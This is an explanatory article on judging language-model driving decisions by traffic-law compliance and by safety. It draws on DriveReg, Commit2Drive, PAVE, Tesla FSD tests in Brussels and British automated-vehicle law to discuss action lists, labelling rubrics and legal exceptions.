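# Judging a language model's driving decisions by compliance and by safety

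## What is being judged: one action chosen from a fixed list

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers have usually split that software into stages. Perception finds the road, the signs and the other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, planning determines what the vehicle will do, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary words, for part of the planning. Many use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

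The model receives a scene, as a written description or as camera images, along with a route intent (left, right or forward) and a list of actions, called the action set. The vehicle that would take the action is called the ego vehicle. The model either picks one action from the set (the choosing task) or gives a verdict on every action in it (the judging task).

The right action depends on the planned route as well as on what the camera shows. In *DriveAction*, a benchmark that draws on recordings from drivers in 148 Chinese cities, Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each model three consecutive camera frames, the navigation instruction, and the vehicle's current and desired speeds. When they removed the navigation instruction from a lane-change question just before a junction, the model often picked a lane that did not fit the route.

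### DriveReg, the running example

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Los Angeles for the AAAI-26 conference, presents a system of this kind called DriveReg and a dataset of 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. DriveReg looks up traffic rules because, according to the paper, they depend so heavily on context and region that writing them all as program code does not scale.

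A vision-language model first receives the ego vehicle's camera images and the route intent. It describes the general layout of the road, then examines the signs, road users and lane markings relevant to the intended manoeuvre. From this it produces a structured description of the scene and a short query for searching the rulebooks.

The query goes to a retrieval stage, which searches a collection of texts. For Boston, the collection holds the city's traffic regulations, the Massachusetts General Laws, the state driver's manual, twelve state court cases and ten common driving norms. A program converts the query and every paragraph in the collection into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It keeps the closest paragraphs above a similarity threshold, splits them into sentences, repeats the search on the sentences and passes on the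 five best matches.

A second language model (GPT-4o in the published experiments) then receives the scene description, the retrieved sentences and the candidate actions. It drops the rules that do not fit the scene and sorts the rest into mandatory rules, whose breach is an infraction, and safety guidelines, which are advice that the law does not enforce by itself. Each candidate action gets a 1 or a 0 for compliance and a 1 or a 0 for safety, with a short explanation that cites the rules. The system's final output is the set of actions with a 1 on both counts:

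$$A^* = \{\, a \in A_{cand} : l_c(a) = 1 \text{ and } l_s(a) = 1 \,\}$$

Here $A_{cand}$ is the set of candidate actions, and $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the marks for compliance and safety. DriveReg therefore performs the judging task. Its verdicts determine a choice only when exactly one action remains, but several may remain, or none. To compare DriveReg with Agent-Driver, an older system that outputs a single plan, Cai and colleagues picked one of the remaining actions at random.

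The full action space consists of turning left, turning right, going forward (at current speed, with acceleration or with deceleration), changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right. Cai and colleagues deliberately kept it small so that the work would stay focused on traffic rules. The route intent then narrows the options. If the intent is left, the candidates are turning left at current speed, with acceleration or with deceleration. An intent of right or forward presumably gives the same three options for that direction. Lane changes fit less neatly, since none of the three intents is a lane change.

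In a case from the first version of *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the ego vehicle is approaching a work zone, where it should reduce its speed. The system identified this and returned "go forward with deceleration". The paper points out that engineers who write rules by hand tend to encode only the main ones and leave out situations such as work zones.

### From the decision to the motion

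The action "Go forward with deceleration" does not specify the exact path or how hard to brake. One part of the software has to turn it into a trajectory, a series of positions over the next few seconds, and another has to turn the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. In their 2024 version, Cai and colleagues estimated that a high-level decision needs renewing about once a second. That suited their system, which took 0.67 seconds to return a verdict alone and 2 seconds to return one with an explanation. They left trajectory planning and control to separate, faster modules. In their road tests, a human drove the car while DriveReg ran alongside without controlling it.

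Where researchers have connected the decision to the motion, the two often do not match. *DriveMA* (2026) describes a persistent gap in driving models that use language, in which a correct decision may not show up in the trajectory. The driving model in *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has one component that picks a speed action and a path action from fixed lists and another that converts the pick into a trajectory. The paper describes this link as a one-to-one mapping that stays fixed after the first stage of training. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) tested the link in a driving simulator and found that the stated decision differed from MindDrive's planned trajectory on 83.5% of frames.

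Different definitions may explain part of that figure, because Zhang and colleagues had to translate MindDrive's seven speed actions into four of their own with different cut-offs. For the yielding actions alone, stop and slow, the mismatch was 19.8%. But definitions cannot explain all of it, because when the researchers forced the decision to a different value, MindDrive's trajectory followed the new decision on only 27% to 30% of frames. In one logged run, the stated decision in five successive frames was to keep a slow or moderate speed, but the planned speed rose, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames. An annotator could have marked "maintain slow speed" as compliant and safe in that scene, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian.

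Zhang and colleagues' own model reduced the mismatch between decision and plan to 1.8% on a ten-route subset. But the car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames, because the software replans at every step. A score on a list of high-level actions is therefore evidence about decisions, and how the vehicle drives has to be measured separately.

### Why use a fixed list at all

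LLaDA, an older system presented in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows the difficulty of judging decisions that aren't chosen from a fixed list. It was an early attempt to make a language model use local driving handbooks, and is now mainly of historical interest. Its input was a plan in words, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected and the text of the local handbook. GPT-4 picked one or two keywords, a search found the handbook paragraphs that contained them, and GPT-4 used those paragraphs to revise the plan. For example, a driver who planned to turn right on red, as San Francisco allows, would learn that New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it.

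LLaDA could answer with any sentence, so nobody could list the correct answers beforehand. For part of their evaluation, Li and colleagues asked 24 people to read its instructions for eight cases and reported that 70.3% thought the instructions strictly followed the relevant local law. Repeating this for every new model would be slow, and the result would depend on who the readers were.

With a fixed list, annotators can label each action before any model is tested, and a program can do the scoring. The amount of labelling is also manageable, since the 30 written scenarios in the first DriveReg paper produced only 76 pairs of scenario and action. Annotators could not label every possible trajectory, because a car can follow infinitely many slightly different paths through the same junction. Hao and colleagues use high-level labels for the practical reason that large models produce coarse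 decisions at a low rate. For a lane change, they record whether the driver starts one and in which direction, but not the detailed path.

A multiple-choice test can offer different options for each scene instead of a fixed list. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives four options for each scene. One is correct, and the other three are plausible wrong answers that a language model generated and people screened. Options written for a particular scene can name the exact manoeuvre it calls for. However, every wrong answer scores the same, whether it breaks a rule or endangers someone, and results for "slow down" in one scene have no equivalent in the next.

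### What the list hides

Each action on the list can cover a wide range of motion. A car at 50 km/h needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, and about 14 metres if it brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. Both count as "go forward with deceleration". If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, only the gentle braking ends in a collision, yet the action has a single row in the table and a single safety label.

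Numerical cut-offs help, but developers set them differently, so the same word can permit different driving in different tests. Fu and colleagues define "slow down" as a drop of more than 40% of the starting speed and "slow down rapidly" as a drop of more than 80% (reading the relative change in their formula as a magnitude, since the formula cannot work otherwise). Zhang and colleagues count any drop of more than 1 metre per second over three seconds as slowing, unless the car ends up almost stationary, which counts as stopping. A car that goes from 10 to 7 metres per second over three seconds is therefore slowing down under Zhang's definition but maintaining its speed under Fu's.

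DriveReg's list also has no entry for stopping or waiting. One of its real scenes shows the ego vehicle about to turn right at a red light in Singapore, where the law prohibits this. If the candidates are three ways of turning right, none of them is the lawful action, which is to wait for green. Annotators then have to read "turn right with deceleration" as including a full stop at the line, or mark all three candidates non-compliant and leave the model with no compliant action to choose. Test designers should add an explicit "stop and wait" action, or at least write down which reading applies.

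*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes "wait" and "reverse" in its list of actions. It also attaches time intervals to the actions over a 6.4-second horizon, so a plan can slow first and wait afterwards. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) separates yielding to another road user from stopping for a fixed constraint, such as a stop line or a red light. This distinction is useful for judging compliance because different rules govern the two.

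| Work | Speed actions | Direction actions | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (DriveReg) | current speed, acceleration, deceleration | turn left or right, go forward, change lane left or right | no entry |
| Fu and colleagues (MindDrive) | speed up, slow down, slow down rapidly, maintain slow, moderate or fast speed, stop | turn left or right, change lane left or right, straight, follow lane | "stop" |
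| Peng and colleagues (Counterfactual VLA) | accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, wait, reverse | straight, turn left or right, keep lane, change lane left or right | "wait" |
| Zhang and colleagues (Commit2Drive) | stop, slow, keep, accelerate, each with a target value | none | "stop", with a stopping distance |
| Hao and colleagues (DriveAction) | stop, decelerate, keep | left, right, straight, U-turn, forward-left or forward-right, lane changes, bypass left or right | "stop" |

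A longer list is not necessarily better, because each extra action adds labels to every scenario and annotators may disagree over fine distinctions, such as between "slow down" and "slow down rapidly". Some rules also fall outside all five lists. For example, Ma and colleagues include questions about headlight use, but choosing a speed or direction neither satisfies nor breaks a headlight rule.

### Two verdicts on each action

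An action is compliant if it obeys every binding traffic rule that applies in the scenario. An action is safe if it keeps the risk of harm acceptably low, by whatever test the rubric states, the rubric being the written instructions for labelling. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so together they form four cells:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | lawful and safe | lawful but unsafe |
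| **Non-compliant** | unlawful but safe | unlawful and unsafe |

DriveReg's final output contains the actions that are both compliant and safe (the top left cell). DriveReg labels no action as safe but non-compliant (the bottom left cell), because its rubric counts an action as safe only if it is also compliant.

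## Why a lawful action can be unsafe and a safe action unlawful

DriveReg's published examples include two different verdicts on accelerating near a crosswalk. In one Boston scene, the ego vehicle is approaching an empty crosswalk, and the system classified accelerating as "compliant but not safe". Cai and colleagues explain that this matches the common-sense advice to take care near a crosswalk even when it is clear. The 2024 version of their paper has a companion scene with pedestrians on the crosswalk, where they count accelerating as non-compliant because the driver has to yield.

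The action has the same name in both scenes, but a fact in the second triggers a traffic rule. The table adds two more cases to fill the remaining cells.

| Scene | Action | Compliant | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty crosswalk ahead | go forward with deceleration | yes | yes |
| Empty crosswalk ahead | go forward with acceleration | yes | no |
| Pedestrians on the crosswalk | go forward with acceleration | no | no |
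| Red light in Britain, empty junction, ambulance stuck behind | edge forward over the stop line | no | yes |

### Lawful but unsafe: rules set a minimum

The legal duty to yield at a crosswalk does not cover every pedestrian in it. DriveReg's Boston collection includes part of Chapter 89 of the Massachusetts General Laws. Under section 11 of that chapter, drivers at a crosswalk without a working traffic signal must yield to a pedestrian who is on their half of the road, or who is approaching from the other half and is within 10 feet of theirs.

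Suppose a pedestrian is 15 feet from the driver's half of the road. The car is 45 metres from the crosswalk, doing 50 km/h on a road with a higher limit. Section 11 does not apply yet, so accelerating is lawful. At a normal walking pace, the pedestrian reaches the 10-foot mark, where the rule begins to apply, about a second later. A driver who has stayed at 50 km/h and takes one second to react can still stop just in time by braking hard. A driver who has spent that second accelerating briskly, which was lawful, is now doing about 58 km/h and will stop roughly six metres too far along.

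Legislators can move the 10-foot mark, but they need some cut-off, because drivers have to be able to see when a duty begins and police officers have to be able to prove that it had begun. Any cut-off leaves some dangerous actions lawful. Legislators also cannot foresee every situation. When a ball rolls out from between parked cars, a careful driver slows down because a child may follow, though few traffic codes have a rule specific to this situation.

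Driver's manuals fill some of these gaps with advice. The Massachusetts manual tells drivers who have the legal right of way to make sure that the other driver is actually yielding. Cai and colleagues used this sentence in a written scenario about driving straight past a T-junction at constant speed, which they labeled both non-compliant and unsafe. The sentence supports only the "unsafe" label, because it is meant for drivers who already have the right of way. Without the rulebook, GPT-4o answered "compliant, not safe", which fits the sentence better but counts as wrong under the paper's answer key.

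How many actions count as lawful but unsafe depends partly on whether the rubric includes general duties of care, which many traffic codes contain. Section 3ZA of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, for example, treats driving as careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and careless driving is an offence. If annotators apply that section, almost every clearly unsafe action becomes unlawful, and the compliance label mostly repeats the safety label. Test designers who want the two labels to measure different things should judge compliance by specific rules only and record breaches of a general duty separately.

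### Unlawful but safe: rules are broader than the dangers behind them

A solid line down the middle of a road marks a stretch where overtaking is usually dangerous. It still applies when the road is empty and the driver can see half a kilometre ahead. A rule that drivers can follow without judging the risk each time will forbid some safe actions.

Good examples of safe but unlawful driving are hard to find because many codes already contain the obvious exceptions. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so getting round a parked van this way, a popular example of a harmless breach, is lawful in Britain. Drivers may also cross the line to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

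A tractor is not on that list, so on a long, clear stretch a driver may cross the line to overtake a cyclist doing 8 mph but not a tractor going at the same speed. The tractor takes a little longer to pass, but if nothing is coming for half a kilometre, the difference in risk is tiny. Overtaking the tractor is therefore unlawful but, by most tests of risk, safe.

Whether a driver may cross the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance pass depends on the country. Under Rule 219 of the Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while still complying with all traffic signs, so a British driver who edges over the line commits an offence. Section 38 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to clear a path at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren, and German lawyers generally accept that this can justify carefully crossing the line when there is no other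 way to make room. The same manoeuvre can therefore get different compliance labels in the two countries, even though it is equally safe in both.

Annotators and models that work from memory can also miss exceptions to traffic rules. Massachusetts lets drivers pass a stopped school bus on the other side of a divided road, and turn left on red from one one-way street into another. GPT-4o marked both actions non-compliant when it had no access to the rules. An annotator who remembered the general rules but not these exceptions would make the same mistakes.

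A driver in Massachusetts can also break the law without endangering anyone. In *Commonwealth v. Larose* (2019), the state's highest court held that a driver who crossed the line at the right edge of the road once, for two or three seconds, had broken the law on marked lanes. One of DriveReg's written scenarios applies this rule to an ego vehicle that moves briefly onto the shoulder without an emergency. DriveReg labels the move non-compliant. It also labels the move unsafe, because its nested rubric counts every non-compliant action as unsafe, whether or not anyone is near the shoulder. A rubric that scored safety independently of compliance could mark the same move safe.

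Driving data gives only a rough idea of how often such cases arise. In the simulator dataset behind Commit2Drive, Zhang and colleagues found that the expert driver's decision broke a traffic rule in 2.4% of the labelled training frames, or about 4,700 of 196,769. Some of those breaches may have been dangerous, and some may be labelling errors, so the share of safe breaches is probably lower.

Other datasets leave these cases out. For DriveAction, Hao and colleagues removed recordings in which the driver broke a traffic regulation, for example by crossing solid lane markings. This is sensible because the benchmark treats the human driver's action as the correct answer. As a result, though, no correct answer is meant to be unlawful, so the benchmark cannot show how a model handles a harmless breach.

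### The law's own two definitions

British law treats safety and legality as separate criteria for automated vehicles. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel autonomously both "safely" and "legally". Under subsection 7, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

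A vehicle therefore has to meet both standards, and a good safety record does not excuse frequent infractions. Neither standard demands perfection, since even "legally" allows some risk of an infraction. The Act's test applies to what a vehicle can do in a given place and circumstances, not to single actions. Test designers can borrow the Act's separation of the two standards, but it gives no threshold for labelling an action such as "turn right with deceleration".

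The government then partly recombines the two criteria. When ministers decide whether a vehicle can travel safely, the Act requires them to have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) contains a draft with ten principles. Under the first, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and follow the Highway Code, which makes obeying the law evidence of safety.

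This link is looser than DriveReg's. Under DriveReg's rubric, a single breach of a mandatory rule makes an action unsafe, whereas a minister only has to give the first principle particular regard, along with nine others. The principle also covers more than legality. The Highway Code contains advice as well as legal requirements, so a vehicle could break no law and still do badly on the principle.

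The department included lawfulness partly for practical reasons. The draft sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, and respondents to an earlier call for evidence described such drivers by their behaviour, including obeying traffic laws. Some respondents wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early deployments will be too small to show a statistically significant difference. Examiners can check whether a vehicle obeys signs and speed limits before approving it, but measuring its collision rate takes years.

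Several principles can conflict with the first. The third calls for "contextually appropriate action" to avoid or minimise harm, and the eighth calls for safe responses to emergency services. For the car with an ambulance stuck behind it at a red light, the first principle favours staying put, while the third arguably favours moving. The draft principles have no order of priority.

The government does not appear to have issued a final statement by early December 2026. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which the transport technology association ITS UK published in September, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. Section 1 of the Act was not yet in force when the Act became law.

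### Whether an automated car may break a rule to avoid harm

In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, asked whether an automated car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision or to let an emergency vehicle through. Their joint report of January 2022 recommended that the government publish a safety standard. According to the Department for Transport, the commissions had consulted on three possible standards and found opinion divided. One was that the car should be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. A car that drove lawfully into a crash it could have avoided might meet that standard, because someone else would be to blame.

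In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue for permitting automated vehicles to break traffic rules, using speeding and mounting the pavement as their main cases. They think current traffic rules do not suit these vehicles, but that a separate rulebook would be a mistake. They propose that governments, with input from citizens, define "ethical goal functions" that set how much weight a vehicle gives to different outcomes. Developers would then optimise driving for safety within those weights.

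The best argument for putting safety ahead of compliance is that legislators write short, strict rules because they expect drivers to use judgement in odd situations and police and courts to overlook a sensible breach. Software that follows the rules to the letter is stricter than legislators intended, and it will sometimes choose the more harmful action. For example, an automated car that blocks an ambulance because the light is red makes nobody safer. US regulators already worry about vehicles that get in the way at emergencies, as Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* describes. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix the problem and called vehicles that cannot safely interact with first responders a danger to the public.

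The case against programming cars to break traffic rules starts with the difference between a human driver, who makes one decision to cross a line and can answer for it afterwards, and a developer, who decides in advance for thousands of cars and has a commercial interest in shorter journeys. A programmed exception also depends on the car's perception, because a car that wrongly classifies a junction as empty will cross the stop line. Other people rely on the rules too, as when a pedestrian steps out on a green signal expecting cars to stop at the red one. If a type of breach is repeatedly justified, legislators can write it into the code, as they did for cyclists and parked vehicles in rule 129.

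The objections to letting a car break the law are convincing for routine breaches such as speeding, where the car can obey and arrive a little later. They are weaker in emergencies, because obeying can also cause harm and legislators can't list every emergency in advance. A narrow permission for emergencies therefore seems defensible if someone can state its limits and check that the car stays within them.

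Annotators can label such cases without settling the dispute. The compliance label should follow the law as it stands, including its exceptions, and the safety label should follow the risk. A separate column can record whether a breach was justified. Some benchmarks have a built-in priority order. For example, Ma and colleagues rank pedestrian safety and giving way to emergency vehicles above obeying traffic lights.

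### PAVE: language models that judge whether a breach is legitimate

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, tried to write down the limits of such a permission and have language models apply them. They open by asking whether a self-driving car run by a language model should pass a red light to escape a fire or flood. In their experiments, however, the language models control simulated pedestrians, not cars, in a small two-dimensional town.

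The name stands for the four steps of each decision: perception, assessment, verdict and emulation. The model first lists the dangers in the scene with their distance and severity, what other people are doing, and whether an officer is present. It then gives five scores from 1 to 100. Four of them cover the risk of breaking the rule, the behaviour of others, what people ought to do, and the benefit of a breach. The fifth, legitimacy, rests on three questions:

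- Would obeying the rule cause real harm?
- Is the breach as small as possible?
- Is there a lawful action with the same result?

Each pedestrian has a threshold $\tau$ for the legitimacy score $\ell$. If $\ell < \tau$, the prompt instructs the model to comply, however large the benefit and however many others are breaking the rule. Otherwise, the model may choose to break the rule. In the last step, the model acts, and it is supposed to break only the rule that stands in the way.

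In the first experiment, a fire breaks out in a café and the way out crosses a road with a red signal. With GPT-4o, PAVE pedestrians chose to break the relevant rules at 81% of their decision points during the fire, and they broke unrelated rules 2% of the time. Yehia and colleagues compared them with simulated people who had memory and plans but none of the PAVE steps. The comparison group broke the relevant rules only 12% of the time and unrelated rules 31% of the time, and some of them queued at the red light during the fire.

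Another experiment tested the opposite failure, in which a permission for emergencies spreads to cases of mere convenience. Simulated pedestrians who were 15 minutes late for a meeting watched scripted characters cross on red. The ordinary pedestrians followed them 58% of the time, and the PAVE pedestrians 4% of the time. When the researchers removed only PAVE's gate, an explicit test of legitimacy, the figure rose to 39%. The gate therefore prevented most of the spread, though a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, still crossed 10% of the time.

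The experiments do not show that a car could be trusted with the same permission. Yehia and colleagues decided beforehand that a fire justifies a breach and lateness does not, and they acknowledge that they tested no contested cases. The threshold also depends on personality, with lower values for risk-taking characters. That makes sense for simulating a crowd, but the lawfulness or safety of a car's action should not depend on a personality setting in its software.

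In a version of the fire experiment, officers told pedestrians to hold back, and the pedestrians obeyed 94% of the time. The paper counts this obedience as a success even where the legitimacy score was high enough to permit a breach. Anyone judging safety separately would first have to ask whether waiting there was dangerous.

PAVE's three questions still help annotators who record whether a breach was justified. Overtaking the tractor fails the first, because staying behind it only delays the car. Edging over the line for the ambulance passes all three if waiting would delay urgent help, the car moves no further than it must, and there is no room to pull aside.

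### A deployed system: Tesla's in Belgium

Tests in Belgium of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, show how judgments of compliance and safety can differ on real roads. FSD drives the car itself and is not a language model choosing from a list of actions. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved FSD, legally classes it as driver assistance rather than self-driving and holds the human driver responsible throughout.

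Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety organisation, tested FSD on streets around Brussels. The results reached the press in September 2026, for example in Sinkewicz's *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (2026). A November article, Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026), gives more figures and quotes the testers' report. In 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, FSD drove at an average of 44 km/h. It displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, and it drove at 50 km/h moments after correctly recognising a 30 km/h sign.

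The test also covered six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. FSD did not show the correct speed limit in any of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times. The testers concluded that FSD neither recognises cycle streets nor responds properly to their rules. None of this is the kind of justified rule-breaking Reed and colleagues have in mind.

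Yet the same report describes FSD as often yielding to cyclists unprompted, which is rather at odds with the article's title. Overall, RDW concluded that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 RDW test runs. According to newmobility.news, Swedish investigators were surprised that FSD routinely exceeds posted limits. So one regulator judged the system good for safety, while testers and investigators elsewhere found that it often drives unlawfully. Both findings can be correct, because one is about safety and the other about compliance with the law.

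Tesla's evidence for safety consists largely of collision rates. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard compares driving with FSD to manual driving on the same classes of road. It notes that the fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which may influence when drivers switch the system on. Even a perfectly controlled average would cover many actions at once, so it could not show that driving at 44 km/h on a particular 30 km/h street is safe.

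A car braking hard from 44 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop, compared with 5 metres from 30 km/h, and the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* lists shorter braking distances among its reasons for the limit. The limit protects people who do not appear in a single camera image of that street, such as a child about to step out from behind a parked car. An annotator looking at the image might mark the speed as safe because nobody is in the way. But annotators need evidence that the danger the rule guards against is absent before they label a breach as safe, and an image of an empty street does not provide it.

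## Deciding whether an action is compliant

Annotators can reach a compliance label in seven steps:

1. Fix the jurisdiction and the date.
2. Collect the sources of law for that place.
3. Find the rules that apply to this scene and this action.
4. Separate mandatory rules from safety guidelines.
5. Check the exceptions to each mandatory rule.
6. Settle any conflict between rules.
7. Give the label and cite the rule behind it.

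In DriveReg, Cai and colleagues count an action as compliant if it breaks none of the relevant mandatory rules that the search returned. An action therefore counts as compliant if the search misses the rule that forbids it. The opposite error, a false "non-compliant" label, happens when annotators overlook an exception or mistake advice for law.

### The place, the date and the sources

The relevant jurisdiction is often smaller than a country, so annotators need to know the city's driving rules as well as the national ones. One of the written Boston scenarios in the 2024 version of DriveReg involves overtaking at an intersection, which the city's own regulations prohibit. GPT-4o classified the manoeuvre as compliant when it was not given the rulebook.

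Annotators also need the date of the scene, because the signals at a junction can change. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, a right turn crosses the oncoming lane. Drivers facing a plain green light may turn right through a gap in the traffic. According to the Land Transport Authority's *Red-Amber-Green arrows enhance road safety* (2024), the authority has been adding arrow signals to control these turns since 2018, and drivers at more than 1,200 junctions may now turn right only on a green arrow. DriveReg's Singapore images come from nuScenes, a driving dataset published in 2020, so some of the junctions may have gained arrows since. An annotator who looks up such a junction today could mark a turn as unlawful even though it was lawful when the camera recorded it.

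Besides the court cases and driving norms, DriveReg's Boston collection holds only parts of the written rules, which Cai and colleagues list in their 2024 version:

- Articles IV and V of the city's traffic regulations, on one-way streets and the operation of vehicles
- sections 1 to 12 of Chapter 89 of the Massachusetts General Laws
- Chapters 4 and 5 of the state driver's manual

Statutes and city regulations create legal duties, and court decisions settle what their words mean, as *Larose* did for marked lanes. Norms don't create legal duties by themselves, but a norm in one country can be law in another. For example, DriveReg treats the zipper merge, in which drivers take turns where a lane ends, as an American norm, but section 7 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires it.

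The 2024 list also omits Chapter 90, which contains Massachusetts's basic speed limits and its school-bus rule. DriveReg still labelled the school-bus scenario correctly, because the driver's manual repeats the exception for divided roads. Manuals are useful for finding rules, but annotators should then check the statute, since manuals simplify the law and may not reflect recent amendments.

### Finding the rules that apply

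Cai and colleagues tested DriveReg's search on 20 hard Boston scenarios. A search succeeded only if its five results included every regulation on the answer key. DriveReg's search succeeded in all 20, while two standard keyword methods and a reproduction of LLaDA's search each succeeded in 10 to 12. This is a clear improvement, but with only 20 scenarios, a system that missed a rule in one scenario out of ten would still get a perfect score about 12% of the time.

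The design has two other weak points. Five results cannot cover a scene that depends on six separate sentences. Because DriveReg splits paragraphs into sentences before its final search, it can also return a rule without the exception in the next sentence.

A complete set of rules doesn't help if the description of the scene is wrong. Some of DriveReg's failures on real images were perception errors, such as mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one. Written descriptions can also leave out the decisive fact. One question in the supplement to DriveCombo, the multiple-choice benchmark, is about the maximum speed and cites a rule for fog with visibility under 50 metres, but the written description doesn't mention fog. The accompanying images may show it, but Ma and colleagues also run a text-only version of the benchmark.

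Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, replace the search for similar text with a search by tags. They took four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard and split them into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of scene. They also built a hierarchy of 227 scene tags, such as "T-intersection", and recorded which tags each provision requires. A provision applies when the scene has all of them:

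$$K \subseteq Q$$

Here $K$ is the set of tags the provision requires, and $Q$ is the set of tags that describe the scene, including the broader categories above each tag. So a rule that requires both an urban road and a crosswalk does not match an urban road without a crosswalk. A similarity search might still return that rule because its text has so much in common with the scene description.

When Jian and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to match the provisions to tags, it found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. For instance, it often added "intersection" to a provision that mentioned only traffic lights. They then left the model unchanged and trained a short sequence of numbers for each tag, which the model processes along with the prompt. With these added, 76% of the tags it assigned were correct, and it still found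 95% of the correct ones.

The model then turns the provisions that apply into a list of what the driver must do and a list of what the driver must not do. The test scenes came from OnSite, a Chinese dataset of 5,897 scenarios. Jian and colleagues cut these into 104,608 segments, starting a new one wherever a feature such as the road markings changed. Many segments had identical tags, so the test covered only 896 distinct combinations of tags. The researchers worked out the correct requirements for these by hand and compared the model's lists with their own.

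| Task | Best baseline | Jian and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to scene tags | 0.513 | 0.804 | 29.1 points |
| Deriving what the driver must do | 0.364 | 0.733 | 36.9 points |
| Deriving what the driver must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 | 38.2 points |

All the scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra items. The best baseline in each row was the same language model with a more conventional search. The paper calls the gains for requirements "relative", but they are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the requirement scores roughly doubled.

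However, the scores for requirements are based on shared words, which is a poor measure of legal correctness. If the correct requirement is "do not exceed 60 km/h" and the model writes "do not exceed 80 km/h", four of the five words match, so the answer scores 0.8. That is above the system's average, but a car that follows the answer could be speeding by 20 km/h. A better test would use the derived requirements to label a list of actions and count the wrong labels.

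In a field test, Jian and colleagues installed their system as a monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a Chinese driving competition, where it checked each vehicle's movements against the derived rules. It flagged 85% of the vehicles for illegally crossing lane markings. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate.

### Telling law from advice

The "not compliant" label in DriveReg's T-intersection scenario is based on advice rather than a legal requirement. The Massachusetts manual advises making sure that the other driver is yielding. The label could still be correct if a statute required this.

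The closest rule is section 8 of Chapter 89, which is in DriveReg's collection. It requires the driver on the left to yield to the driver on the right when two vehicles reach an intersection at about the same time. It doesn't require the driver with the right of way to check that the other is yielding. But Chapter 90 makes it an offence to drive negligently in a way that might endanger the public, and a driver who saw another car pulling out and kept going might be committing that offence.

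Either provision could make the action unlawful, but only if another vehicle is there. No other vehicle appears in the published scenario, so the "not compliant" label has no legal basis unless the full scene contains, for example, a car arriving from the right at the same moment. In that case, annotators should cite section 8 instead of the manual.

The safest way to decide whether a sentence in a driving manual is binding is to trace it back to a statute or regulation, and to treat it as a safety guideline if there is none. A single manual can contain both law and advice. The same one supplied the school-bus exception, which is law, and the T-intersection sentence, which is advice. Wording is also an unreliable test. Jian and colleagues prompt their model to look for words such as "should" when it identifies requirements. That may work for translated Chinese statutes, but in the British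 Highway Code "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, so a model given the same prompt would classify much of the Code's advice as law.

### Exceptions, and the turn on red

DriveReg's main example of regional difference is a right turn on a red light, which is legal in Boston and illegal in Singapore. Both labels are correct, but the manoeuvres are not equivalent. A right turn in Boston stays on the near side of the road. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, it crosses the oncoming lane, like a left turn in Boston.

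Singapore allows drivers to turn left on red at some junctions, the equivalent of turning right on red in Boston. Under the Land Transport Authority's *Motorist Brochure*, a driver at a "Left Turn On Red" sign must stop, then give way to pedestrians crossing and to vehicles coming from the right.

| Turn at a red light | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Near-side turn | right turn: lawful after stopping, unless a sign forbids it | left turn: unlawful, unless a sign permits it |
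| Far-side turn | left turn: unlawful, except from one one-way street into another | right turn: unlawful |

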